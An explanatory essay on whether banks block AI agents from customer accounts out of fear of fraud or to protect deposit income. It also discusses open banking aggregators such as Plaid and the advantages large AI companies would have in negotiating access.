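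A customer with $5,000 sitting idle could earn at least $165 a year instead of $5 by switching accounts. Many people don't switch because it takes an afternoon, but an agent could do it for them without taking up their time.

The $47 billion is a calculation of what is at stake rather than a forecast. It assumes that all of the money would start earning 3%, but people and businesses need some of it for next week's bills. *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) reports that technical obstacles and depositors' inertia make a mass movement unlikely soon. If a tenth of the balances moved, the cost to banks would be closer to $5 billion, though it would rise if they raised rates for everyone to stop customers leaving. In McKinsey's base case, cited in *AI agents are coming for your bank's easy money* (Mukherjee, 2026), $65 billion of banks' interest income worldwide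 is at risk.

Most of what the banks lost would go to their depositors, so the loss is hard to count as a harm. But borrowers might lose out, because banks use cheap deposits to fund loans.

Limiting agents to read-only access doesn't fully protect these deposits either. Once a savings provider has the customer's account number, it can withdraw $5,000 through ACH with her permission, despite her bank's ban on agents moving money. Banks therefore have a reason to care about the price of data even if no agent ever makes a transfer through their websites.

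### Telling the two motives apart

A bank might keep AI agents out because they could be hijacked, or because an agent that works perfectly could find the customer a better account. Its announcement will mention the risk of hijacking in either case. But the order in which the bank opens different types of transactions to agents is evidence of its motive, because the two concerns would lead it to rank those transactions differently.

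| What the agent does | Risk of theft | Cost to the bank if all goes well |
|---|---|---|
| Moves idle cash to the customer's own savings account elsewhere | Low, if the bank has verified the account | High |
| Pays a new shop by bank transfer | High | Some lost card income |
| Buys from a new shop with the bank's credit card | High | None, since the bank earns a fee |

A bank worried mainly about theft would first let agents make savings transfers to a fixed destination, up to a daily limit. Britain's free mandates already allow transfers like this. If a bank let agents make card purchases but still refused savings transfers, that policy would be hard to defend on security grounds.

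JPMorgan's conduct so far doesn't fit a purely commercial explanation. In November it began blocking agents from shopping with credit card details that customers give them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). Those purchases earn the bank fees and don't drain idle deposits. The bank may want to steer customers to a shopping agent it controls, but fear of fraud and disputed purchases is the simpler explanation.

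The smaller banks that Yang describes admit agents, even though they face the same prompt injection attacks with fewer security staff. They also have less idle money to lose and new customers to gain, which suggests that commercial incentives influence whether a bank admits agents. The evidence is weak, since these banks may simply tolerate more risk.

Comparing many banks would give better evidence. If deposits drive the restrictions, banks with the most non-interest-bearing money should restrict agents most, even when their fraud losses are similar to other banks'. Regulators could collect these figures and require banks to publish fraud rates for payments by agents and by people, along with the conditions an outside agent must meet. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, has ruled out "unvetted" agents, according to PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026), but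 the term means little unless agent makers can find out how to get vetted.

Officials may have their own reason for wanting agents restricted. Albu reports that regulators have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions, and bank executives have contacted the Federal Reserve about the spread of agents. If millions of agents moved deposits on the same day, even a sound bank could run short of cash. A daily limit on how much agents can move would reduce that danger while still letting customers earn interest.

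Retailers that sell advertising, such as Amazon, have the same mixture of motives, since agents skip the ads. If a shop that blocks an agent would admit it, with the same safeguards, in return for a commission on each sale, security was probably not the main obstacle. Such a commission can at least replace the shop's lost advertising income, whereas a bank has no equally obvious way to recover the income from deposits that customers move elsewhere.

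### Did open banking create new gatekeepers?

Regulators wanted open banking to reduce banks' control over their customers, but a few aggregators now stand between banks and customers. At JPMorgan, the country's largest bank, Plaid alone accounted for 57% of outside requests in June 2025. Four aggregators (Plaid, Yodlee, Morningstar and Akoya) account for more than 95%, according to EMARKETER's *How JPMorgan’s ‘open banking’ fees are playing out*. Shares at other banks may differ.

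The fee agreements could strengthen the large banks and aggregators that sign them. Only a very large bank can name a price and expect aggregators to pay it. Plaid can afford a fee that might ruin a smaller aggregator, and nobody outside its deal with JPMorgan knows whether it also got a discount. The American Fintech Council's *Statement from AFC CEO, Phil Goldfeder, on the Plaid–JPMorgan Agreement* (2025) warned that private deals like this one favour the largest incumbents. The council represents companies that would rather not pay, but secret prices do make it hard for a newcomer to know whether it can compete.

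There is also good evidence on the other side. Plaid connects more than 7,000 companies to over 12,000 financial institutions. Connecting each company directly to each institution would take 84 million connections, but with Plaid in the middle it takes about 19,000. A two-person company can therefore launch an app that works at most banks, which would otherwise take years. The number of apps reaching JPMorgan more than doubled in the two years to 2025, mostly before the bank charged anyone.

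Research across countries also finds that new firms enter the market. In *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry* (2024), Babina, Bahaj, Buchak and colleagues found that investment in financial technology companies rose after governments adopted open banking policies, and that small British businesses used open banking to form relationships with new lenders. But entry doesn't guarantee that customers benefit. He, Huang and Zhou showed in a theoretical paper, *Open Banking* (2023), that sharing data can leave all borrowers worse off if it makes the new lenders too much better than banks at judging risk. Lenders may also treat a refusal to share data as a sign that the borrower is risky.

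The evidence suggests that open banking made it easier to start an app but harder to start an aggregator. Both can be true because apps depend on aggregators.

### Large and small AI companies

A new AI company can already benefit from this arrangement. In November 2026 Plaid began supplying read-only account connections for the AI assistant Instinct, so that American users could discuss their finances with it (PYMNTS's *Plaid Powers Instinct AI Assistant’s Ability to Have Personalized Financial Conversations* (2026)). But Instinct's maker now depends on Plaid, which can supply the same data to every competing assistant.

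Small companies would find it harder to offer agents that make payments, because licences and insurance cost roughly the same however many customers a company has. If they cost $500,000 a year, a company with 100 million users would pay half a cent per user, while one with 10,000 users would pay $50. A cheaper licence for agents that only read accounts or make small payments would narrow that gap.

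Even if every company pays the same fee per request, a large AI company can cover its fees from subscriptions or advertising until its smaller competitors give up. It can also bargain, because a bank that refuses the country's most popular assistant may lose customers to a bank that accepts it, whereas refusing a start-up's agent would lose it a few customers at most. Private deals would therefore tend to give the largest AI companies lower fees and lighter liability, and perhaps a head start of a year or two.

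Mukherjee expects that software companies that control AI agents could take over banks' relationships with customers, leaving banks only to hold the deposits. If millions of people ask the same assistant where to keep their savings, its maker could charge banks to appear in the answer. Banks would then pay fees rather than receive them, as JPMorgan does under its contracts, and customers might still end up with a worse account than they could have had.

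Regulators could limit the advantage by requiring each bank to publish its prices and conditions for agents and offer them to any operator that qualifies. Bulk discounts would have to reflect real savings, and no AI company could buy exclusive access. Small developers would still have to win over people who already use an assistant from Meta, Google or OpenAI, but the bank wouldn't have chosen an assistant for its customers.
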